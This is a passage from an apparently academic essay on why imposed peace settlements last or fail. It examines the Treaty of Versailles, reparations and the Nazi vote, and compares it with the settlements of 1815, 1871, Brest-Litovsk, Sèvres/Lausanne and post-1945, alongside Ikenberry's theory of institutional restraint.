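The closest parallel between states is a treaty that requires one state to disarm while its rival stays armed. The disarmed state would face much the same danger as rebels who hand in their weapons, and if Walter is right, it would probably want a guarantee from someone other than the victor. Toft's point about combining benefits with a credible threat also seems to apply between states, since it doesn't depend on the two sides sharing a government.

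Disarmament does not seem to be the only obstacle to settling civil wars. If it were, separatist wars should be easier to settle than others, because partition would let both sides keep their armies. Yet only one of the seven separatist wars in Walter's data ended in a successful settlement, and that settlement, in Sudan, kept the country whole. Walter suggests that governments refuse to give up territory because they fear looking weak to other enemies, so rivals who could safely live apart may still fail to agree on a border.

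## The Versailles settlement and its collapse

People who doubt that imposed settlements last usually point to the Treaty of Versailles, which ended the war between Germany and the Allies in 1919. Germany signed under threat of invasion, spent the next decade getting the terms reduced, and started another war in Europe twenty years later. Historians disagree about whether the terms failed because they were harsh, because the victors did not enforce them, or because the victors stopped cooperating.

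### How the Allies set the terms

The Allied leaders opened their conference in Paris in January 1919 without any Germans. According to 1914-1918-online's article *Versailles, Treaty of* (2021), they feared that talking to the Germans in person would reopen the question of who had caused the war, and that German arguments might divide the Allies. German delegates received a draft on 7 May and could reply only in writing. Their replies changed little, though the Allies agreed to a plebiscite in Upper Silesia, which the draft had given to Poland. Germany also got six months instead of three to demolish its fortifications east of the Rhine, according to the US State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army*.

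Few treaties fit the definition of an imposed settlement as well as the Treaty of Versailles. The armistice of November 1918 had already left Germany unable to resume the war. In June 1919 the Allies gave it a few days to accept the treaty or face invasion. The German government resigned, and shortly before the deadline the National Assembly agreed to sign unconditionally.

The Germans had expected a peace based on President Woodrow Wilson's principles because they believed that an agreement made just before the armistice guaranteed one, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Paris Peace Conference and its Consequences*. They therefore felt deceived as well as coerced, and the effects of these two grievances are hard to separate.

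### What Germany had to accept

Germany lost an eighth of its territory and a tenth of its population, along with half its iron ore and a quarter of its hard coal production. France recovered Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had annexed in 1871, and received the Saar's coal mines. Germany gave up all its colonies and could not unite with Austria unless the League of Nations agreed.

The treaty limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, and its navy to 15,000. It banned conscription, an air force, submarines and tanks. Germany could not keep troops or fortifications in the Rhineland, defined as all German territory west of the Rhine and a strip 50 kilometres wide to the east. Allied troops would occupy the area west of the river and withdraw in stages over fifteen years.

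In Article 231, Germany accepted responsibility for the damage that it and its allies had caused through their "aggression". The article gave the Allies a legal basis for demanding reparations, and Article 232 limited the claim to specified categories of damage to civilians. Germans called Article 231 the "war guilt clause", though it doesn't contain the word "guilt". *The Myths of Reparations* (Marks, 1978) points out that the treaties with Austria and Hungary contained nearly the same clause and neither country took it as a declaration of guilt.

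The Allies did not set total reparations until 1921, at 132 billion gold marks, about $33 billion. They threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, if Germany did not accept within days. France called up conscripts to carry out the threat, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Notes on International Affairs from April 10 to May 10* (1921).

The total was partly for show. Germany was to issue three series of bonds: A bonds for 12 billion marks, B bonds for 38 billion and C bonds for 82 billion. The text in the US State Department's *Schedule of payments, May 5, 1921* (1921) shows that the Allies would issue the C bonds only once Germany's regular payments were large enough to service them. Those payments came to 2 billion marks a year plus a quarter of the value of German exports. (Another 1 percent of exports went toward interest on the part of the debt not yet covered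 by bonds.) Each bond required a yearly payment of 6 percent of its face value. If $E$ is yearly exports and $B$ is the total value of the bonds in circulation, both in billions of marks, Germany could service the bonds when

$$2+0.25E\ \ge\ 0.06B$$

For the A and B bonds alone, $B$ is 50, so exports of 4 billion marks would have been enough. All three series would have required exports of almost 24 billion, more than twice the 1913 level. This supports Marks's view that the real demand was 50 billion and that the C bonds existed to mislead Allied voters, who expected Germany to pay for everything. The disadvantage of announcing the larger number was that German voters heard it too.

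### Fifteen years of revision

The main changes after 1921 were a mixture of agreements and unilateral acts:

| Date | Change | Agreed or unilateral |
|---|---|---|
| January 1923 | France and Belgium occupy the Ruhr to collect overdue reparations | Unilateral, by two of the victors |
| 1924 | Dawes Plan lowers payments and arranges a foreign loan | Agreed |
| 1925 | Locarno treaties confirm Germany's western border and the demilitarized Rhineland | Agreed |
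| 1929–30 | Young Plan lowers payments again, and the occupation of the Rhineland ends early | Agreed |
| 1931–32 | Reparations stop, first for a year and then for good | Agreed, though the final convention never took effect |
| March 1935 | Germany reintroduces conscription | Unilateral |
| March 1936 | German troops enter the Rhineland | Unilateral |

A long series of German defaults lay behind the early agreements. France and Belgium entered the Ruhr just after Germany had missed its coal quota for the 34th time in 36 months. German workers and officials there refused to cooperate, and their government supported them by printing money, which destroyed the currency. Germany gave up this resistance in September 1923. Marks calculates that the occupation eventually brought in nearly 900 million gold marks after expenses.

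But the occupation was a political failure for France. Britain considered it illegal, the franc was falling, and France needed American loans. The bankers who were to finance the Dawes Plan insisted on conditions that made it almost impossible to punish future defaults. The plan set Germany's yearly payments to rise from 1 billion marks to 2.5 billion, and Germany paid nearly everything it owed while the plan was in force.

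At Locarno, Germany negotiated as an equal. Germany, France and Belgium promised to respect their common borders and the demilitarized zone, and Britain and Italy guaranteed the arrangement. Germany made no such promise about its border with Poland.

The Young Plan spread Germany's reduced reparations payments over 59 years. In return for Germany's acceptance, the Allies withdrew their last troops from the Rhineland in June 1930, more than four years early. France had wanted a permanent commission to inspect the zone but gave up this demand during the negotiations, so the victors had no inspectors there after the troops left.

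President Herbert Hoover proposed a one-year halt to payments in 1931, during the Depression. At Lausanne in July 1932, the creditors agreed to end reparations in exchange for a final payment of 3 billion marks. They then privately agreed not to ratify the deal unless the United States forgave their own war debts, which they knew it would not do. Germany never made the final payment.

After Hitler came to power in January 1933, he stopped seeking permission to depart from the treaty's terms. In March 1935 he announced conscription, which the treaty banned, yet three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a much larger navy than the treaty allowed. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, France and Britain protested but did not use force.

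The peace lasted until 1939 if only wars count as failure, but if any use of military force counts, it could be said to have failed in 1923, when the victors sent in troops to protect their terms, much as in the disputes Maoz studied.

### Were the terms too harsh?

In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued that Germany could not pay what the Allies wanted and that trying to make it pay would ruin Europe. *Keynes and the cost of peace* (MacMillan, 2018) describes how such criticism led to the popular view that the treaty's cruelty was to blame for Hitler's rise and the war that followed.

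Germany's actual payments do not fit this view very well. It paid a total of about 20 billion gold marks, roughly what the treaty had required as a first instalment by May 1921. Under the Dawes Plan it paid about 7.5 billion marks and received at least as much in foreign loans over the same period. Keylor (2013), in *The Demonization of Versailles*, cites the historian Stephen Schuker's finding that Germany paid no net reparations, because it covered them with American loans and later defaulted on those too.

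Reparations are also a poor explanation for the German inflation, which began during the war and grew much worse between mid-1921 and the end of 1922, when Germany was paying very little. Prices were most stable in the late 1920s, when Germany paid the most. Marks cites German government records showing that leaders delayed tax reform and currency stabilization in 1922 and 1923 because they hoped to get reparations reduced.

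The loans weaken the case against Keynes somewhat, because borrowing postponed the burden and added the risk of withdrawals. At the end of 1930 Germany owed foreigners a net 15.8 billion marks, by one estimate Marks cites, and about two-thirds of its debt was short-term. Foreign lenders eventually took most of the loss, but Germany first went through a crisis when they tried to get their money out.

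The treaty also saved Germany money by limiting its army. Hantke and Spoerer (2010), in *The imposed gift of Versailles*, estimated what would have happened if the Allies had dropped both reparations and the army limit in 1924. Germany spent 3.28 percent of GDP on its military in 1912 but only 0.93 percent in 1928. France and Britain cut their military spending to about 83 percent of its pre-war share of GDP, and the same cut would have left Germany spending 2.72 percent. If Germany's neighbours had felt threatened and rearmed, German spending might have returned to 3.28 percent.

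| 1924–29, in billions of marks | Neighbours see Germany as peaceful | Neighbours feel threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Reparations Germany paid | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Military spending it avoided | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| Net effect of the two clauses | Cost of 1.6 | Saving of 0.6 |

The military figures allow for the extra taxes that more army spending would have brought in. Either result is small for an economy that produced 70 to 90 billion marks a year in the later 1920s. The estimate shows that the treaty did not bankrupt the government, but not that Germans should have found it easy to accept. Many Germans would have gladly paid for a larger army and had no reason to count the savings as a benefit.

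### Would enforcement have saved it?

In *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946), the French economist Étienne Mantoux replied to Keynes that Germany could have paid much more, citing what Hitler later spent on weapons. According to Moorhouse's *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*, Germany spent more than 60 billion marks on rearmament before the war, more than the A and B bonds combined. The comparison probably overstates what a democratic government could have paid, because Hitler spent most of that money inside Germany and didn't have to convert it into foreign currency or face voters.

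Marks's stronger evidence is how Germany responded to Allied pressure. In the summer of 1921, while Allied troops occupied the area around Düsseldorf and held customs posts in western Germany, Germany paid its first billion marks in full. The Allies then gave up the customs posts, and Germany paid little more in cash until the Dawes Plan took effect in late 1924. Marks adds that a leading British expert who helped draw up the plan estimated that taxes as high as those in the victors' countries would yield a surplus of about 4.5 billion marks a year. That was well above the plan's highest annual payment, though the expert doubted that Germany could transfer so much abroad.

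Germany could have paid more, and force did make it pay, but the victors would have had to keep applying that force for decades. At each new default, they would have faced the same choice as France in 1923, when it enforced the terms and lost the support of Britain and the United States. British leaders thought their own economy needed a quick German recovery, so they had little interest in collecting large sums from Germany. Marks concludes that it was "unwise to inflict the insult without rigorous enforcement". The Allies could have avoided that mistake either by enforcing the terms or by demanding less.

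The limits on German arms held up better than reparations. Keylor writes that Germany had systematically violated the disarmament clauses by 1933. But Hantke and Spoerer report that spending on secret rearmament in the 1920s never exceeded a tenth of the official military budget and that the army went only slightly over its limits. Both accounts could be accurate, since Germany could have violated the clauses systematically without building a large army.

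One reason for the difference may be that reparations required Germany to act every month, and each coal delivery was another chance to default and reopen the dispute. Germany could comply with the territorial terms by doing nothing, and some of those terms have lasted. Alsace-Lorraine has remained French except during the German occupation in the Second World War, and Germany never recovered its colonies.

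### A strong loser and a divided coalition

A third group of explanations starts from the balance of power. Germany had about one and a half times as many people as France, and the war had devastated northern France but destroyed very little German industry. To Germany's east, smaller and weaker states had replaced the Russian and Austro-Hungarian empires. In an article that Keylor reviews, Marks argues that the treaty left Germany the greatest state in Europe economically and politically, and potentially militarily.

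The large coalition that had defeated Germany soon broke up. The US Senate rejected the treaty, which also ended a joint American and British promise to defend France against German attack. Russia, which had fought Germany until its revolution, took no part in the settlement. Britain turned back to its empire and wanted a balance of power between France and Germany.

Fearon's model shows why this could be so damaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full coalition would have beaten Germany with probability 0.95 in 1919, and that each side would have lost the equivalent of 0.1 of what was at stake by fighting. Terms that gave the victors 0.95 of the stakes would have been inside the bargaining range. If France and a few small allies later had only an even chance of winning, Germany would concede at most 0.6 without fighting. The 1919 terms would then be far outside the range, even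 if Germany had grown no stronger.

This explanation also accounts for the weak enforcement. Even with almost no army, Germany avoided paying most of its reparations because its creditors disagreed about whether to collect them. It openly broke the military clauses only in 1935, when the last foreign troops had been gone for almost five years and France could no longer count on other countries to help enforce the treaty. The timing fits Werner's finding that peace tends to fail when relative power changes.

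But a change in power explains only part of what Germany did with its new freedom. Most German parties wanted to revise the treaty, but Hitler also wanted to conquer a vast territory in eastern Europe. No revision of the treaty would have satisfied that aim, so the causes of the Second World War include the reasons he came to rule Germany.

### The treaty and the Nazi vote

Anger at Versailles alone does not easily explain the Nazis' electoral rise, which came years after the treaty and soon after Germany had obtained major concessions. The Nazis won under 3 percent of the vote in May 1928, nine years after the treaty. They won 18.3 percent in September 1930, less than three months after the last Allied troops left the Rhineland, and 37.3 percent on 31 July 1932, three weeks after the agreement to end reparations. Meanwhile, the number of unemployed rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million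 in 1932.

*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) tests whether spending cuts and tax rises help explain the surge in the Nazi vote. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from 1930 to 1932, imposed these measures by decree across the country, but they hit some places harder than others. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues compared each city with itself over four elections and found that a one-standard-deviation fall in city spending was associated with a rise of about 0.42 standard deviations in the Nazi vote share (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.68). They found a similar pattern for tax rises when they compared neighbouring districts on either side of state borders. Unemployment had a limited direct effect on the Nazi vote because workers who lost their jobs were more likely to turn to the Communists.

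Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2021), in *Financial crises and political radicalization*, studied the failure of Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, in July 1931. Incomes fell 7.8 percentage points more in cities that depended on the bank than in other cities. The failure also raised the Nazi vote in those cities by up to 2.9 percentage points between 1930 and 1932, about 15 percent of the average gain. These cities had not been more favourable to the Nazis before the crash. The effect was about 6 points in places with a long history of antisemitism. Nazi propaganda blamed the crisis on Jewish financiers, and Danatbank's best-known manager was Jewish. The failure of another large bank, which the press had not singled out in the same way, did similar economic damage but did not raise the Nazi vote as much.

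These are good reasons to think that the Depression and the government's response to it won many votes for Hitler. But neither study can measure the effect of Versailles, because the treaty applied to the whole country. The model that Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used for cities is roughly

$$\text{Nazi}_{ct}=\beta\,\text{spending}_{ct}+\gamma X_{ct}+\mu_c+\delta_t+e_{ct}$$

where $c$ is a city, $t$ is an election and $X$ stands for local unemployment and output. The term $\mu_c$ captures whatever stays the same about a city, and $\delta_t$ captures whatever changes everywhere at once. A grievance that all Germans shared would disappear into these two terms, however strong it was. The comparison shows why some cities moved toward the Nazis more than others, and it leaves open why the party had such a large potential audience.

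The treaty may also have contributed to the economic causes. Brüning pursued austerity partly because he hoped that visible suffering would win foreign sympathy and help end reparations. According to Doerr and colleagues, conflict with France over reparations limited the help that the German central bank could give Danatbank. In December 1929, a referendum campaign against the Young Plan also brought Hitler national attention and money from right-wing donors. The referendum failed, but 5.8 million people voted in favor.

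The treaty gave the Nazis a cause that almost every German party shared, and the Depression seems to have turned that cause into votes for them in particular. Resentment of the treaty was already common in 1928, when hardly anyone voted for the Nazis, so it cannot have been enough to bring Hitler to power. It is much harder to say whether he could have won without it. Hantke and Spoerer report that most historians consider Versailles necessary for the Nazis' rise, but no election data can test that directly.

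### What would have had to be different

The failure of Versailles disproves the claim that imposed terms always last, but a single case can't show how often they fail or whether the same victors would have done better by negotiating. Harshness alone doesn't convincingly explain the collapse, since the far more severe settlement imposed on Germany after 1945 lasted.

The Rhineland is the closest to a direct comparison of imposed and negotiated terms. Germany had to accept a demilitarized zone there in 1919 and freely agreed to the same zone at Locarno in 1925. Hitler broke both commitments on the same day in 1936, and Britain and Italy, which had guaranteed the Locarno agreement, did not use force to defend it. Who governed Germany and whether anyone would fight to keep its troops out seem to have mattered more than who had written the terms. The comparison is imperfect because Germany already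 had to accept the zone when it agreed to it at Locarno, and many Germans may have regarded the second promise as part of the first.

A lasting American and British guarantee to France would probably have helped the most. It would have kept the balance of power closer to that of 1919, and a more secure France might have been willing to make concessions sooner. Lower reparations with a fixed total would have meant fewer disputes among the victors and fewer occasions for default. The Allies might also have got more in return for their concessions if they had offered them earlier, while German democrats were still strong enough to take credit for them. (Many Germans never believed that their army had lost the war, and it isn't clear that any terms based on defeat would have satisfied them.)

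MacMillan, quoted in 1914-1918-online, thinks events might have gone differently if German democracy had been stronger and the Depression had not happened. That is plausible, but the victors could not write either into a treaty. They had more control over whether their terms could last through a bad decade, but by 1930 the Rhineland clause depended almost entirely on the goodwill of whoever governed Germany.

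## Other settlements after major wars

Some harsh settlements have lasted much longer than Versailles, and others have collapsed within months. Victors set very different terms after the Napoleonic Wars, the Franco-Prussian War, the defeats of Russia and the Ottoman Empire in the First World War, and the Second World War. They also differed in how much say they gave the loser and how long they could enforce the terms. These cases help test the political scientist John Ikenberry's theory that a victor makes its gains last by limiting its own power.

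### France after Napoleon

Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia made peace with France twice. In May 1814, after Napoleon's first abdication, they let France keep its borders of 1792 and asked for no indemnity. France even had a seat at the Congress of Vienna, which redrew the map of Europe, and its envoy Talleyrand formed a secret alliance there with Britain and Austria against the other two victors. But Napoleon returned from exile in March 1815, the French army failed to stop him, and the Allies had to defeat him again at Waterloo. Their most generous settlement had lasted less than a year. (The terms may not deserve the blame. The Allies had sent Napoleon to Elba, an island close to Italy, and let him keep a small army.)

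The peace of November 1815 was much stricter. According to de Graaf's *The Allied Machine*, France went back to its borders of 1790, owed 700 million francs and had to pay for 150,000 occupying troops. Allied ambassadors met in Paris several times a week to supervise the settlement. Prussia wanted to take all the land France had annexed since the seventeenth century, but the other three powers thought this would make another French attack more likely. In terms of Fearon's model, the allies could have demanded more but chose not to.

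The occupation also gave the Allies a bargaining tool, since they could offer to reduce it in return for political concessions. By 1816 the Duke of Wellington, who commanded the troops, was worried about the extreme royalists who dominated the French parliament. He urged Louis XVIII to dissolve it and offered to reduce the occupying army in return. The king did so, and 30,000 soldiers went home in 1817. Wellington knew that the troops caused unrest, and he warned his men that a single shot in Paris could turn the whole country against them.

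France suspended its payments during a financial crisis in November 1816, according to FutureLearn's *The Occupation of France after the Battle of Waterloo*, and Anglo-Dutch bankers then lent it the money to continue. In October 1818 the five governments agreed at Aix-la-Chapelle to end the occupation two years early. The agreements in Hansard's *Convention between his Britannic Majesty and his Most Christian Majesty* required the troops to leave by 30 November and France to pay a final 265 million francs. The French prime minister, the Duke of Richelieu, objected that such quick payments were draining France of coin, and the Allies let him spread them over eighteen months instead of nine. They also invited him to join their "present and future deliberations".

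On 15 November France and the four victors signed a public declaration of unity, and France again had a say in the powers' decisions. The victors were still ready to fight France, however, and made a secret military agreement about garrisons for the fortresses that faced it.

France did not go to war with any of the four until 1854, when it joined Britain against Russia in the Crimean War. Until that war, the great powers had a practice of settling disputes together, known as the Concert of Europe. Choi, who studies how security institutions respond to power shifts, considers it relatively effective during that period. Some of the terms changed much sooner. Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, and the powers, now including France, negotiated its independence at a conference in London. By 1860 France was revising the settlement by force, and it recovered Savoy that year by helping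 the kingdom of Sardinia fight Austria.

### Frankfurt and Alsace-Lorraine

After defeating France in 1870–71, the new German Empire took Alsace and part of Lorraine and demanded 5 billion francs, about seven times the indemnity of 1815. Although Paris had surrendered, Adolphe Thiers, who led the new French government, bargained the demand down from 6 billion francs and kept the fortress town of Belfort by allowing a German victory parade in Paris. A newly elected assembly accepted the preliminary terms by 546 votes to 107. France had more say in the resulting Treaty of Frankfurt than Germany had in the terms of 1919, but the treaty was still closer to an imposed settlement than a negotiated one.

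German troops stayed in part of France as security for the indemnity, an arrangement that *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein, 2004) calls a collateral occupation. France borrowed the money and finished paying in September 1873, about six months early, and the troops left. The indemnity and the occupation were over within three years, but the loss of Alsace-Lorraine had no end date and remained a grievance for decades.

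Even so, France and Germany stayed at peace for 43 years. France was too weak to fight Germany alone, since Germany's population grew from about 41 million to 65 million by 1910 while France's stayed below 40 million. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, also worked to keep France from gaining allies. In 1875, when France was rebuilding its army, a German newspaper asked whether war was in sight, and Britain and Russia warned Germany not to attack. Britain and Russia seem to have helped prevent the kind of early attack on a recovering loser that Powell's model describes.

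The balance changed in the 1890s, after Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse and France allied with Russia. France still did not start a war to get the provinces back. The crisis of 1914 began in the Balkans, and Germany declared war on France. The grievance over Alsace-Lorraine probably contributed to the war by making reconciliation with Germany very difficult and an alliance with Russia more attractive. France recovered the provinces when Germany lost the war.

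### Brest-Litovsk

Germany imposed even harsher terms on Russia in 1918. The new Bolshevik government had opened peace talks in December 1917, but in February its chief negotiator, Leon Trotsky, refused to sign and declared that Russia was leaving the war anyway. German troops advanced again and met little resistance, and Germany then presented worse terms. Lenin threatened to resign unless his colleagues accepted them. Under the treaty of 3 March, Russia lost Finland, Poland, the Baltic provinces and Ukraine, which together had about a third of the old empire's people and most of its coal. A further agreement in August required Russia to pay 6 billion marks.

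Hundreds of thousands of German soldiers stayed in the east to hold this territory while Germany fought its last major offensives in France. The offensives failed, and the armistice of 11 November required Germany to renounce the treaty. The Soviet government annulled it two days later, after its terms had lasted eight months.

Russia had not recovered in the meantime and was fighting a civil war. The terms collapsed because Germany lost on another front. A researcher who measured only the balance of power between Germany and Russia could easily miss this. Russia's weakness also limited what it could take back. The Red Army reconquered most of Ukraine, but Finland, Poland and the Baltic states remained independent for the next two decades.

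### Sèvres and Lausanne

The Ottoman sultan's government signed the Treaty of Sèvres in August 1920 while Allied troops occupied its capital, Constantinople. The treaty would have put the port of Smyrna under Greek administration, created an independent Armenia, made Kurdish independence possible and given Britain, France and Italy control of Ottoman finances. A rival government in Ankara, led by the general Mustafa Kemal, rejected it, and the Ottoman Empire never ratified it.

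The people who signed the Allies' terms could not carry them out, because by 1920 the sultan controlled little beyond his capital. *To Dictate the Peace*, a doctoral dissertation on military occupations, treats local elites as agents who weigh how obedience will hurt them at home and abroad. It counts the occupation of France after 1815 as a success. The French king controlled his country and owed his throne to the occupying powers.

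The Allies were also unwilling to enforce the terms themselves. They relied mainly on the Greek army, and in October 1921 France made a separate agreement with Ankara. Turkish forces drove the Greek army out of Anatolia in 1922. Turkey bargained as an equal at Lausanne, where talks ran from November 1922 to July 1923. It let the conference break down for two months rather than accept the Allied draft.

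The Treaty of Lausanne left Turkey with roughly its present borders, no reparations and no foreign control of its finances. In return Turkey gave up the former Arab provinces and agreed to demilitarize the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Greece and Turkey also agreed to a compulsory exchange of well over a million people, and the treaty dropped earlier promises to Armenians and Kurds. The governments at the conference negotiated the settlement, but people without an army to represent them had no part in it.

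Most of the borders set at Lausanne have lasted for more than a century, although Turkey fought in Cyprus in 1974. In the 1930s Turkey grew dissatisfied with the demilitarization of the straits, as Germany did with that of the Rhineland. Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936. Turkey instead asked the other signatories for a change that year, and they agreed to one at Montreux in July. This suggests that negotiated terms may be easier to revise peacefully. But Lausanne also matched the balance of power much better than Sèvres had, so its success doesn't show what negotiation achieved by itself.

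### Germany and Japan after 1945

The victors of the Second World War imposed more on the losers than the earlier victors had. Germany surrendered unconditionally and lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory. The Allies divided the rest into four occupation zones with no national government. Japan lost its empire but kept its emperor and a national government, which worked under American orders. American officials drafted its new constitution, in which Japan renounced war.

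West Germany and Japan at first had no say in the terms imposed on them, but within about ten years they were helping to shape the arrangements that replaced those terms. West Germans elected a government in 1949, and in 1951 their country joined France and four others in placing their coal and steel industries under a common authority. In 1955 the occupation of West Germany ended and the country joined NATO, the American-led military alliance. Japan signed a peace treaty with most of its former enemies in 1951, and its occupation ended the next year.

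Edelstein examined 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and found that more failed than succeeded. Occupiers usually need a long time to succeed, but a long stay provokes nationalist resistance and makes the occupier's own public impatient. Edelstein argues that an occupied population is more willing to accept a long occupation under three conditions: it needs help to rebuild, it fears the same outside threat as the occupier, and it believes the occupier's promise to leave. West Germany and Japan, where occupation succeeded, met all three conditions. Both countries were in ruins and feared the Soviet Union.

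The economic help depended partly on that threat. As Edelstein notes, the United States first wanted to limit German and Japanese industry and encouraged industrial recovery there only after the Cold War began. A victor without a new enemy might have kept the limits much longer.

### Ikenberry's theory of restraint

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) describes the winner of a major war as having a windfall of power. The winner can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to convince them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. Ikenberry argues that it can do this by binding itself and them to institutions such as alliances and trade rules.

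Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading state could take 90 percent of the yearly gains from cooperation for ten years, but only 60 percent for the next thirty, after the others had recovered. If it accepted rules that gave it 75 percent throughout, it would do better over the forty years, counting in years' worth of total gains:

$$10\times 0.9+30\times 0.6=27\;<\;40\times 0.75=30$$

After the tenth year, the others could have 40 percent of the gains outside the rules instead of 25 percent within them, so they will leave unless leaving would cause them yearly losses greater than the extra 15 percent. This is another commitment problem. Ikenberry argues that institutions become harder to leave as governments and businesses organize themselves around them. Rules may also increase the total gains, so that even a smaller share is worth having.

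Ikenberry compares such an order to a constitution, which makes losing an election less dangerous by limiting what the winner can do. He expects institutions to work best when the leading state is far stronger than the rest and the members are democracies. A much stronger state has more to offer, and a democracy's promises are more believable because outsiders can see how it makes decisions and can try to influence them.

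In Ikenberry's account, Britain tried to use institutions in 1815 but could not get binding commitments from monarchies, whose policies could change with the ruler's mood. President Wilson had a better opportunity in 1919 and mishandled it. The United States came closest to the model after 1945, although Ikenberry acknowledges that it tried to bind other states while limiting its own commitments as much as possible.

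The French case fits poorly with the emphasis on democracy. Peace between France and the victors lasted almost twice as long after 1815 as peace between Germany and the western Allies did after 1919, even though more of the powers were democracies in 1919. Roberts (2001), in *Pushing Restraint*, complained that the book needed more history, and the events of 1814 to 1818 support that complaint. France regained its place among the powers in steps, after an occupation and large payments, so the victors combined restraint with a good deal of coercion.

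### Was it restraint after 1945?

Reviewing the book, Roland (2003) describes Ikenberry's view that the United States built two orders after 1945, one to contain the communist countries by traditional means and one to govern relations among its partners. This creates the main difficulty in testing the theory, since West Germany and Japan may have cooperated because American power was restrained, because they feared Soviet power, or because they had lost so completely that they had little choice. Ikenberry accepts that the Cold War makes the effect of institutions hard to judge.

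Germany's division provides a rough comparison, because both halves came out of the same surrender. The Soviet Union dominated East Germany and used tanks to suppress an uprising there in 1953. When the Soviet government stopped using force to protect its allies in 1989, the East German regime collapsed within months. West Germany stayed in NATO after the Soviet threat had faded. This supports Ikenberry's claim that restraint makes an order more acceptable, though West Germany was also much richer. It is weaker evidence about war, because neither half fought its former occupier.

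The years after the Cold War are a better test. Contrary to many scholars' expectations, NATO did not weaken, and Germany and Japan did not start balancing against the United States. Germany accepted a limit of 370,000 troops in the treaty that preceded its reunification in 1990. It later cut its forces to about half that number, which it would hardly have done if it resented the limit. Ikenberry also credits Western institutions with making a united Germany in NATO less threatening to Soviet leaders, although their country's economic crisis left them little room to resist.

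Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that institutions can bind a dominant state. Schweller argues that an institution serving a strong state can bind only weaker ones, while an institution independent of that state is too weak to restrain it. On this view, shared values and trust in American intentions kept other democracies from turning against the United States, so lasting institutions were "a consequence, not a cause" of peace.

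In *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller, 2002), Henry Nau adds that Ikenberry's own explanation begins with unequal power and democratic government, which would make institutions a secondary cause. Robert Jervis finds Schweller more convincing about what restrains a great power at the moment of decision, but he argues that institutions can change what states want and can do before that moment arrives. For example, Germany has no nuclear weapons largely because NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. If Jervis is right, an institution may keep the peace without having to stop a determined government.

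The test after the Cold War was also fairly short. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, which gave NATO members a common threat again. Ikenberry's *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) revisits the theory in light of the Iraq War, China's rise and the first Trump administration's attacks on the order. A leading state can evidently tire of its own restraint, and the theory explains why weaker states stay in an order better than it explains what happens when the leading state wants to leave.

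### Comparing the settlements

The table lists Lausanne separately from Sèvres, because it replaced it.

| Settlement | Main demands | Loser's voice | Occupation | Who enforced it | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna and Paris, 1814–15 | Borders of 1790; 700 million francs | Large in 1814, small in 1815, equal from 1818 | 1815–18 | Four victors acting together | 38 years without war between France and a victor | Gradual revision, then wars from 1854 |
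| Frankfurt, 1871 | Alsace and part of Lorraine; 5 billion francs | Some | Until 1873 | Germany, while France was isolated | 43 years | Germany lost the First World War |
| Brest-Litovsk, 1918 | About a third of the population; later 6 billion marks | Almost none | Most of the ceded land | Germany | 8 months | Germany lost in the west |
| Sèvres, 1920 | Much of Anatolia; control of finances | Almost none | Constantinople and other areas | Mainly the Greek army | Never ratified | Turkish victory over Greece |
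| Lausanne, 1923 | Arab provinces; demilitarized straits | Equal | Allied troops left in 1923 | Mostly self-enforcing | Most borders still stand | Straits terms revised by agreement in 1936 |
| Germany and Japan, from 1945 | Unconditional surrender; territory; new political systems | None at first, large by the 1950s | Japan to 1952, West Germany to 1955 | The United States and its allies | No war with the victors since | Agreements gradually replaced the occupation terms |

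The clearest pattern is that settlements lasted longer when the victors stayed strong and willing enough to enforce them. The victors did so in France after 1815 and in West Germany and Japan after 1945, and Germany did for decades after 1871. The treaties of Brest-Litovsk and Sèvres collapsed when the armies enforcing them were defeated. Settlements also lasted longer when the losing side had a government that could carry out the terms and had some reason to.

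The harshness of the terms does not follow the same pattern. The mildest terms, those of 1814, failed within a year, and the most sweeping, those of 1945, led to the longest peace with the victors apart from Lausanne. Occupation doesn't guarantee a long peace, since foreign troops were present in every short-lived case except 1814. After 1815 and 1945, the victors brought the loser back into their councils, and peace lasted a long time. Germany never did this for France after 1871, but that peace still lasted 43 years, even though France did not accept its losses.

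Five well-known cases are not a representative sample, because historians remember many of them for lasting so long or failing so badly. The cases are also connected, since the First World War ended the Frankfurt settlement and produced both Brest-Litovsk and Sèvres. Six factors that are each present or absent can combine in $2^6=64$ ways, and five cases cover at most five of them. Less famous settlements might change the pattern, though Napoleon's terms for Prussia in 1807–08 fit it fairly well. They took about half of Prussia's territory and limited its army to 42,000 men, and Prussia went back to war in 1813, after Napoleon had lost most of his army in Russia.

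## The unequal treaties with China and Japan

From the 1840s, Western governments used war and the threat of war to obtain trading privileges in China and Japan. They did not replace either country's government, and Japan had not lost a war. Japan did not declare war on any Western state before 1904 (Li, 2016, *Equal or Unequal*). It signed its first treaty with the United States in 1854, after Commodore Matthew Perry brought warships into Edo Bay. In this *Treaty of Peace and Amity*, the two governments said they wanted "firm, lasting, and sincere friendship".

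Japan took about forty years to get rid of foreign courts on its soil, and China took a hundred. The treaties were durable in that sense, though few people in either country came to accept them.

### What made the treaties unequal

The most resented term was probably extraterritoriality, under which a foreigner accused of a crime was tried in a court run by his own government. Kayaoglu, in *Legal Imperialism* (2010), counts 44 Western courts in Japan's ports in the mid-1880s. Around 1926, Britain, the United States and France had 62 such courts in China.

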